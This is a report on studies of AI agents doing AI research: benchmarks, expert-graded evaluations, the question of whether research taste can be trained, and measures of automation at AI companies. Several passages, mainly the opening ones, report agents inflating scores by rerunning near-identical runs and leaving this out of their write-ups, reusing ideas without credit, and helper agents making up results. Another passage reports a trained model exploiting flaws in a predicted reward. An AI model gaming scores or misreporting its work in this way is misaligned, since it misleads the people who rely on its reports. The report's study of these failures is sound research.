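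On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. But it made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no gain.

Both agents overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, the same source of false gains as in the search for better training code. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also wrote at length about new mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A company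 that used these agents would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time they saved.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while Owen and Bye were finishing the study, had probably learned about SDPO in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. No model matched the original paper's score, even when Owen and Bye supplied its text. Coming up with a good idea was therefore only part of the difficulty, since the agents also had trouble making it work and sticking with it after early failures.

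InnovationEval has so far used only one human method, SDPO, and it is hard to match because researchers try many ideas and publish the ones that work. The agents didn't match a successful paper, but a typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not match it either.

Results from the speed contests are mixed. Prime Intellect's agents found no fundamentally new method, even when they had no internet access and so could not be distracted by other people's entries. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports a more encouraging result from a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one GPU. Fable 5 added new ideas to the existing record, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made only shallow changes. People have worked less on this contest than on some others, so it may have had more easy improvements left.

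### Whole studies, graded by people who had done them

Many research questions have no score to beat, and part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on such questions with "shadow evaluations". An agent worked on the central question of an unpublished paper, and one of the paper's authors reviewed the agent's version as if for a conference. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewer had spent months on the same question.

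They did this with two papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with \$3,000 of model use, GPUs for experiments and internet access.

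The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1, but they were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents also did all the engineering without help, including repairing rented GPU machines that kept crashing.

Problems began when the early experiments gave disappointing results. The personas agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but it settled on one after five hours because a quick test looked positive. The detector agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using small experiments that could easily have missed a real effect. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

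The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds, this copy never recommended acceptance. It objected, as Nguyen did, that six failed measures don't prove that every measure would fail. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats in response. Neither started over with a new approach, and both finished with more than half of their \$3,000 unspent.

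The AI reviews listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. This suggests that the agents couldn't judge which criticisms mattered. But Kirgis and colleagues note that they can't tell how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. They were also co-authors of the evaluation, whose core team acknowledges that some members are known for thinking runaway self-improvement unlikely in the near future. Random variation between reviewers is less of a concern. Two NeurIPS committees judging the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, but such disagreements matter most for borderline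 papers, and scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 aren't borderline. The evaluation also lacked a comparison with people who had only six days.

A rerun of the detector study with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own coding agent, had a similar result. Sol found a real dataset to test on, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to data. But Sol spent its whole \$3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper.

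Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. The same restriction may have lowered Fable 5's score on InnovationEval.

### Judging a proposal

A company with thousands of agents could generate far more research ideas than it could try, so it would help if a model could pick out the good ones. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models can do this. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

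The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart, and that researcher's preference counts as the correct answer. Other researchers' scores agreed with this answer 77% of the time. The 19 models tested agreed with it between about 41% and 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Fable 5 scored the 60%, and it was the only model to do better than chance by more than the usual margin of error. That isn't strong evidence of skill. If a model has no skill, it still has a chance of nearly 3% of scoring 60% or more on 92 pairs. With 19 such models, the chance that at least one does so is

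$$1 - (1 - 0.028)^{19} \approx 42\%.$$

Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, which is some evidence that its result was more than luck. It also improved with more reasoning when scoring one proposal at a time. But these results come from the same small set of proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs.

Baig and colleagues also examined why the models so often disagreed with the researchers. Both the researchers and the models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but the models often judged by this anyway. With the question hidden, the models' accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

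### How far to trust the experts

The researchers' 77% is also less reliable than it looks, because their agreement depended heavily on which judgements Baig and colleagues counted. The table gives the results for pairs of proposals written for the same question.

| Judgements counted | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
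| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Before any filtering, the researchers agreed about half the time, as expected by chance. Discussion didn't improve agreement overall, and seems to have helped only where a researcher ended up strongly confident. The 83% comes from fewer than 20 pairs. Most of the test's 92 pairs combine proposals written for different questions, which gave Baig and colleagues more pairs to use.

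The 77% therefore describes how well experts agree on clear cases. The researchers explain on the Anthropic blog that human judgement is the only available standard for such questions, so they looked for cases where people agree. This is reasonable for a test, but a company choosing between research proposals would also face many unclear cases.

Imperfect labels also limit how well any model can score. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently recognises it with probability $q$. Two researchers then agree with probability

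$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

For this to equal 77%, $q$ has to be about 0.87. A model that always picked the better proposal would therefore match the labels only 87% of the time.

In many cases there may be no right answer for the researchers to recognise, at least not yet. Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 23% of cases, people had different expectations about the science, such as how well a technique would carry over to other settings, which might take an experiment to settle. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Misreading accounted for another 17%.

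A reader of the post announcing *TASTE* raised the further objection that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. The models used little reasoning and couldn't search the web for related work. More time might help both, but it might help the models more, since they can read a hundred related papers in the time a person needs to read one.

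The labels also record what researchers preferred. TASTE doesn't test which projects would have worked, so a model that matched the experts perfectly would reproduce their mistakes.

### Knowing whether a result holds

Epoch AI, the research group behind InnovationEval, has also tested models on its own everyday work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

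In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on several models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended before the model could give an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The code had worked as written and the numbers were accurate, but the conclusion was wrong. To catch such a mistake, somebody has to wonder why so many answers are missing and read the output from a few of those runs.

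Hong and colleagues stress that an average of 65% doesn't mean the work is two thirds automated. They would have rejected or sent back every piece if an employee had submitted it, and a person still has to find out which third is wrong. They had removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important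 findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so an agent could easily keep its own weak draft when a better one was available.

Models can be careful with results in other settings. When new data seemed to overturn its negative finding, the detector agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. The lead agents in those two studies also caught all five cases in which their helper agents made up or misreported results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents willingly dropped attractive claims that their experiments didn't support.

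This seems to conflict with InnovationEval, where both agents inflated their scores. A difference between models can't fully explain it, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies. Sol left its repeated runs out of the InnovationEval write-up, but in the detector study it registered its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative finding. Only InnovationEval had a score to beat, and Sol could raise its own score by rerunning the same code. If this explains the difference, an agent's honesty in one kind of research is a poor guide to its honesty in another, and companies should be most suspicious of results on tasks with a target score.

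### Good first ideas and poor recovery

Across these studies, models suggest reasonable ideas and can do most of the engineering, but they handle failure badly. The agents in the Kirgis study narrowed their claims, the InnovationEval agents reran the same code, and Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that people had already shown to work. Baidu's kernel agents had a similar weakness, since the experts got their biggest gain by replacing an algorithm that the agents had kept when working alone.

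Anthropic's test covered only a single decision, which may explain why its 64% looks out of line with these results. A researcher had already chosen the problem and done the earlier work, and in the real session a person was there to correct course after the detour. An agent running a whole study has to recover from its own mistakes. If it makes the right decision 90% of the time and never recovers from a wrong one, it has only about a 12% chance of getting through 20 decisions. Noticing dead ends somewhat more often could therefore help a great deal, even if the agent's individual decisions got no better.

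Many of these results describe models that are no longer the best available. Anthropic's next-step figures stop at Mythos Preview, and the agents in the Kirgis study ran on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The newest models in the TASTE paper include Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Of the studies described here, only Hong's November report covers Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The best score on Epoch's tasks rose from 65% to 82% between October and November, if the two rounds are comparable.

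Repeating these tests is harder than rerunning a benchmark. InnovationEval can't show whether GPT-6 Astra would have invented SDPO, because Astra had already learned about it. Each generation of models therefore needs a new human discovery for comparison. Shadow evaluations need unpublished papers and authors willing to spend days on a review. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

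## Whether research judgement can be trained

Models' poor research judgement will matter much less if training can improve it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, debated this with the host, Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel suspects that models learn skills that have checkable examples, and that research judgement has few. Greenblatt thinks AI research is checkable enough, and that skill learned on the checkable parts carries over to the rest.

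### Patel's objections and Greenblatt's replies

Patel credits much of AI's recent progress to an industry worth tens of billions of dollars that turns experts' judgement into RL environments and worked examples. He thinks it would have been very hard to make GPT-3.5 better at coding without such experts. Greenblatt replies that removing the last two doublings of expert-made data wouldn't make a huge difference. He thinks environments improved mainly because companies learned which ones to build and because models now do much of the building. He guesses that companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data. Patel answers that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. His comparison shows that an input can be indispensable even if it is a small share of spending, but not that expert data is.

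Greenblatt argues that AI research can be checked through small experiments. A company can reward a model for how well it trains a tiny language model or image classifier on eight chips. He thinks such tasks are in some ways better for training than mathematics. Someone trying to make training twice as fast can see when they are halfway there, but it may be impossible to tell whether a half-finished proof is close to complete. Improvements in machine learning also tend to add up.

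Patel objects that some advances are new ways of thinking about a problem. His example is scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as its size, data and computing grow. Finding them took a long investigation with no quick score to guide it. Greenblatt considers machine learning a shallow field and points out that scaling laws take very little time to explain. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because an idea that is easy to explain can still be hard to find.

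His better reply is that models mostly lack intuition about the details of experiments. He thinks researchers could probably have used RL to train GPT-3 to reason, and got interesting results in mathematics years before anyone did. He attributes the delay largely to bugs, badly chosen settings and other practical details. If he is right, the missing judgement is closer to what models can learn from small experiments.

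The two also disagree about how far skill carries over. Patel doubts that practice on checkable tasks would prepare a model to run Google or persuade a president. Greenblatt points out that models have improved a great deal since GPT-4 even at work that is hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives some support to each view. Progress sped up on three of its four measures, but those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Models improved on all four, so the evidence is compatible with skill that carries over slowly.

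*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a more direct test. In eight AI research tasks, a model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with about 43% as much computing power, although the uncertainty is large. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn then hid the scoring method from two older models. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54 times, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see their scores. Still, the results suggest that a good part of the models' skill depends on having a score to follow.

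### What it costs to reward a good choice

Greenblatt names "making calls on large experiments" as the least checkable part of AI research. A company gets few attempts at such experiments, and each one is expensive.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of training a model to propose improvements if every proposal is tested. Its example has 100 training updates, each with eight proposals for each of 32 research situations, or 25,600 proposals in all. Testing one means training a model with only 486 million weights, but still takes 45 GPU-hours. The total is 1.152 million GPU-hours, or more than \$16 million.

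Suppose a company has that budget and every experiment uses eight GPUs. The number of experiments it can grade depends on how long each one lasts:

$$\text{one hour: } \frac{1{,}152{,}000}{8 \times 1} = 144{,}000 \qquad \text{one month: } \frac{1{,}152{,}000}{8 \times 720} = 200.$$

Each of the 100 updates needs 256 experiments, so the 200 month-long experiments wouldn't cover even one update. More money would buy more experiments but wouldn't shorten the wait for results. If every update has to wait for them, 100 updates take about four days with hour-long experiments and more than eight years with month-long ones.

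Noise reduces these numbers further. Suppose one method is better than another by one standard deviation of the results from identical runs. If the company tries each method once, the better one scores higher only 76% of the time. To raise this to 95%, the company has to run each method six times. The budget then covers 12,000 comparisons between hour-long experiments but only 16 between month-long ones.

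A month-long project also contains many decisions and may end with a single score. If the project succeeds, training reinforces the bad decisions along with the good ones.

### Practising on small experiments

The obvious way around this is to train on short experiments and hope that the judgement carries over to long ones. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model with 30 billion weights propose changes to training code and rewarded it according to the measured results. Even these short experiments took a lot of hardware. On one of the two tasks, each batch tested 128 ideas on eight GPUs each, using 1,024 GPUs at once.

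Training improved the average idea but not the best one. By the end, 119 of the 128 ideas in a batch were versions of the same two simple changes, up from 51 at the start. An idea that the coding agent couldn't implement scored zero, which penalised ambitious ideas. For example, an idea that scores 0.65 but runs only 60% of the time averages 0.39, less than a simple idea that always runs and scores 0.50. A research group would want the riskier idea, because it needs only one success.

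*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes a system with these same results and asks models what to do next. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change the training objective to improve the best ideas. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b made the same choice as the author, a better coding agent that could implement complex ideas. The paper counts the author's choice as correct, but that doesn't prove it was the better one. When Lin and colleagues later trained their own model to propose ideas, they added a reward for variety and used a much stronger coding agent. The best ideas improved, so both answers may have been partly right.

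Greenblatt also suggests ways to make practice more realistic. A company can plant a subtle bug in a training program and reward a model for finding it. It can also let the model run short fine-tuning experiments on a large model, and make its main models smaller so that it gets more attempts. None of this guarantees that judgement formed on small experiments will hold at full scale. Si and colleagues didn't test whether their best ideas worked in larger models.

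### Predicting results instead of waiting for them

Researchers have already run a huge number of experiments, and a model can learn from the results without running new ones. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two competing ideas from conference papers had worked better. GPT-4.1 did little better than chance. After training on 6,000 pairs, and with a tool for finding related papers, it chose correctly 77% of the time on newer ideas.

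On 45 harder pairs, the trained system got 29 right, while a majority vote of five experts got 22. The sample is small, and taking the best expert on each topic would have given 27. On unpublished ideas, which the system couldn't have seen in training, it was right 63.6% of the time. That lower figure may be closer to what a company would get, because papers seldom report ideas that failed completely.

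Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, used records of 2,653 experiments that had taken about 172,000 GPU-hours. They gave Claude Opus 5 some of the records and had it rank changes it hadn't seen. Its average score, where 0 means no relation to the true ranking and 1 means a perfect match, rose from 0.51 without records to 0.77 with them. In a separate set of tests, records from other models' training runs also raised the average, from 0.63 to 0.73.

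In one setting, Opus 5 scored 0.89 with records and little reasoning, but at most 0.65 without records, however much it reasoned. This gives some support to Patel's view that models need relevant examples. But the examples came from running experiments, which AI agents can increasingly do by themselves, so a shortage of human experts wouldn't necessarily limit the supply of examples.

Lin and colleagues went further and used predictions as the reward. GPT-6 Sol read past results and predicted how much each proposal would help. They then used RL to train Qwen3.8-27B, a much cheaper model, to make proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highly. They periodically ran some of the top-rated proposals and added the outcomes to the results that GPT-6 Sol read. The process needed 200 real experiments and cost about \$56,000.

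They then tested the proposals with real training runs on tasks held out from training. The table shows the average reduction in loss for ordinary language models, in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Model making the proposals | Average gain | Proposals that made things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 53% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 17.1 | 39% |

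The trained model beat GPT-6 Sol in only 57% of research situations, so its lead comes partly from a few large gains. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues kept one family of models out of training, and the trained model still did best on it. This is good evidence that a model can learn to choose better experiments, and that the skill carries over to similar problems. The goal was always a lower loss, though, so the results provide little evidence about Patel's harder cases.

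Predictions can also become less accurate when a model is trained against them. When Lin and colleagues never updated the records, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% to 37%, well below chance. Training had pushed the model being trained toward proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated, just as training against any verifier exploits its flaws. For example, GPT-6 Sol favored one optimizer change that made the real model worse, and the model being trained shifted most of its proposals to the setting where that change applied. With regular updates, accuracy stayed above 60%.

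Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, explain why more training can't fix this. Suppose a predicted reward has a systematic error of at most $B$ and random noise with standard deviation at most $\sigma$. Under standard assumptions, the gap between the best possible score $J^\star$ and the average score after $T$ steps of training satisfies

$$J^\star - \mathbb{E}[J(\theta_T)] \le \varepsilon(T) + O(B^2) + O(\sigma^2).$$

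The first term, $\varepsilon(T)$, is the ordinary gap that shrinks with training. The other terms grow with the squares of the two errors. Smaller training steps reduce the effect of the noise, but neither smaller steps nor longer training removes the systematic error from the guarantee. Yang and colleagues therefore run about 10% of the groups of attempts for real and use the results to correct the predictions. Training was three to four times faster than with real runs alone, and the resulting agents were at least as good.

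Small pilot runs can also help. In Foster, Al Omari and colleagues' *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), one version of an agent tries some of the candidates at small scale, then predicts which candidate is most promising. It took about 15 hours to match the performance the ordinary agent reached in 24. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) recommends sending uncertain choices to a real run or a person.

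Chance limits how accurate such predictions can be. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each to measure how much the scores varied. A simple baseline is to guess that the next score will equal the last one. Current models have eliminated about half of the baseline's error that is not due to chance.

### Learning from researchers' choices

A company can also train a model on what good researchers did. Published papers often leave out how one step led to the next, so *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) maps those steps and has the researchers supply or confirm some of the links. In one example, the researchers decided to start from a paper's own prototype code because earlier systems either didn't carry out their ideas or made only small edits. A model could practise predicting such decisions. AI companies have much richer material in the records of their own staff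 working with agents, such as the sessions Anthropic used to test Claude's choice of next step.

These records show what a researcher chose, but seldom what would have happened if they had chosen differently, so a model that imitates the researcher learns their bad habits too. Greenblatt suggests waiting until it is clear which experiments worked, then rewarding the decisions behind them. This could let the model surpass the researchers, but the same shortage of results limits it for large experiments.

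Expert comparisons are quicker to collect but unreliable. The researchers in the TASTE study agreed only about half the time before filtering, and the expert vote in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance. More careful comparisons might teach a model more.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations in place of experts. It trains a judge to predict which of two papers from the same field and year received more citations, then uses the judge to reward a model for its research ideas. Citations are plentiful, but they take years to build up. As in TastyBench, they could also reward a model for following fashion.

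### Anthropic's two arguments

Anthropic suggests that taste may be one more skill that models lack for a time and then acquire. It compares taste to explaining why a joke is funny or solving linguistic riddles, which models also used to do badly. The comparison is weak because people can check an explanation of a joke in seconds.

TasteVal provides better evidence. The best models are reaching good results much sooner. Their efficiency at designing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Jaffe and Sherburn think this may be a by-product of general progress, so deliberate training could speed it up further. However, the quality of the models' final results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

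Anthropic concedes that the judgement separating a great researcher from a competent one may not come from more data and computing power. If it doesn't, giving AI that judgement would take a new idea.

It also argues that progress needs little of this judgement. Ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this kind of work.

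Jaffe and Sherburn's results partly support this. They had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions. About 72% combined published methods, 20% tuned an existing one, 8% changed a component, and none contained a fundamentally new component. The experts' submissions didn't either, so skilled people evidently do well on such tasks without inventing anything, though a budget of 40 GPU-hours may leave little room for invention.

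But incremental work takes judgement too, and Greenblatt's view counts against Anthropic's because he thinks intuition about ordinary experiments is exactly what models lack. In TasteVal, the strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. This is a failure of incremental research, and a company that automated such work could collect many improvements that aren't real. Repeating experiments also looks like a habit that training could instil, because somebody can check the result by rerunning the experiment.

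### The case for keeping people involved

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that companies should aim for AI that is good at doing research with people, rather than AI that improves itself without them. They observe that models improved at coding because companies worked hard on it. Companies could likewise build tests and training data for research collaboration, from finding a problem to working out why an experiment failed.

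They expect this to be faster and safer than full automation. It would be faster because people and models are currently good at different things. In Baidu's kernel contest, for example, agents with expert guidance beat agents working alone. It would be safer because people could see where the research was going and redirect it.

The speed argument may not last. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people at more and more tasks, and once a model chooses experiments better than its human partner, waiting for the partner slows the work. They offer no experiment comparing the two approaches. Their safety argument doesn't depend on people being better researchers. An autonomous system could pursue a badly specified goal, such as a version of "solving AI" that ignores what people need, and being good at research would make it pursue that goal more effectively.

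### What works and what AI is for

Every training method described here teaches a model to predict or produce results that people had already decided to value, such as lower loss, higher accuracy or more citations. A model could become excellent at this without any basis for deciding what AI should be for.

Suppose a company can use one of two training methods. Method A would raise a model's score for useful work by 6 points, and method B would raise its score for refusing dangerous requests by 4. The company values the model at

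$$w \times \text{usefulness} + (1-w) \times \text{safety},$$

where $w$ is the weight it gives to usefulness. Method A is better if $6w > 4(1-w)$, which means that $w$ is above 0.4. Perfect research judgement would supply the 6 and the 4, but it wouldn't supply $w$. Two people who agree on every forecast can still choose different methods.

Real disagreements often mix questions that experiments can answer with questions they can't. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel criticised Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. He wants an AI that represents him as a lawyer would, and he objects that Claude is supposed to put the good of society ahead of his interests when they conflict. Greenblatt also thinks AI should represent its users faithfully, within limits. He reports that some people, especially at Anthropic, believe it is easier to give a model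 general good values than to make it a faithful representative. He doubts this and says nobody has tested it. A model with good research judgement might design experiments to find out which is easier, but experiments couldn't show whether an AI ought to take its user's side against the interests of others.

A model could learn to predict what most people would want, but somebody would still have to decide whose wishes count and what to do when they conflict. Weston and Foerster therefore want people and AI to define goals and develop the AI's values together. That reason for involving people would remain even if models became better researchers than anyone alive, but it doesn't settle which people to involve. Patel and Greenblatt both worry that a few companies now make these choices for everyone who uses their models, and involving more of those companies' researchers wouldn't change that.

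## Measuring how much of AI development is automated

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll, the company's research staff thought AI had raised their output about fourfold. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not believe AI had even doubled the speed of its research. All three figures could be accurate, because code volume, staff output and research speed are different measures.

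### Counting code

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only lines merged for production. The lines not attributed to Claude include some that nobody typed, such as code that other programs generate automatically.

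A share also doesn't show whether AI replaced human work or added to it. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day and then starts an agent that writes 400 more, AI's share goes from zero to 80% while the engineer writes as much as before. Based on Anthropic's own figures, people there could be writing more code than before or less. If each engineer merges 8 times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% equals $8 \times 0.2 = 1.6$ times the total 2024 output per engineer. If Claude writes 90%, the remainder equals 0.8 times that output.

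Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of output, not its quality. Anthropic also uses two baselines, comparing the latest output with 2024 in one place and with 2021–2025 in another. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose in 2025, so the 2021–2025 baseline should give a slightly smaller multiple.

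Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate from the eightfold figure how much faster Anthropic's researchers have become, though others at METR disagree with the conclusion. The discussion of Kwa's post includes a limit that follows from Amdahl's law if every project needs coding and other work, such as planning and meetings, in fixed proportions. An engineer who spent half the time coding can at most double the amount of code, even if coding becomes instant. For an eightfold increase, coding would have to have taken up more than seven eighths of the time. That is unlikely for most engineers, so something else has probably changed too. AI may have sped up the rest of the work, or each useful result may now involve more code. One participant describes the second possibility, in which a team tries more product ideas because each attempt takes little work, but finds good ones about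 as often as before.

### What staff think they gain

In Anthropic's March poll, the median estimate among 130 respondents was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway. This restriction matters because people also use AI for work they otherwise wouldn't do. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but Claude saved that much labour only if Anthropic would otherwise have assigned someone to do it.

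Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat less than fourfold, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also doubts the fourfold figure, and calls getting better evidence "hard but doable".

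OpenAI polled its staff less directly, asking what share of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer from 101 respondents was 40%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, each person's output rises by a factor of $10/6$, or about 1.7. Someone who believed in a fourfold gain should be willing to give up 75% of the team. The two polls covered different companies, and a team's output may not be proportional to its size, but the gap suggests that answers depend heavily on how the question is asked.

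### Hours of agent work

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That is roughly one agent running around the clock for every person at work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people. By October, the figure had reached 5.7 workdays per researcher, or nearly two agents running around the clock.

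These figures measure the inputs to research. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times the working time produces 3.1 times the scientific output. Working time goes up when an agent gets stuck and keeps trying, and goes down when a better model finishes in half the time.

Use also varies widely between researchers. In August, the median researcher used more than \$600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than \$7,000. By October the median was \$2,400. This increase fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to \$23,000 a day. These sums show how much OpenAI values the agents, but list prices are not OpenAI's own computing costs.

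OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Their computing power had grown a great deal over the same period, so some of the increase would probably have happened without agents.

Some of the more convincing evidence of automation comes from records that OpenAI didn't create to measure it. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and as far as OpenAI knows, they haven't taken them to another channel run by people. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Running more agents wouldn't easily inflate these numbers, but they cover only one kind of work.

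### Success without help

Success rates are more useful to a company. OpenAI published its latest figures in November in a second report also called *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, the share of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The hours are estimates of how long a person would need, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

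A 46% success rate doesn't mean that AI saves 46% of the work. Suppose a person would need $h$ hours for a task, checking the agent's attempt takes $v$ hours, and the person has to start again whenever the agent fails. With a success rate of $p$, the person spends on average

$$v + (1-p)\,h$$

hours on the task. For a three-hour task that takes half an hour to check, a success rate of 46% brings this down to 2.12 hours, a saving of 29%. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. In the same example, those rates would save 62% and 8% of the person's time. The calculation assumes that half an hour is enough to spot every failure and that a failed attempt is worthless.

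The gap between 79% and 25% may partly reflect differences between the two kinds of work. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system, where even kernels with excellent benchmark scores often slow down. A monitoring task may be easy when nothing goes wrong during the run.

Differences this large make the overall success rate sensitive to which tasks people delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving tasks. If monitoring makes up 10% of what researchers delegate and serving the rest, the overall rate is 30%. If monitoring makes up 39%, the overall rate is 46%, even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change between March and October, so The Rundown AI cautions that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work,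 which would lower the overall rate.

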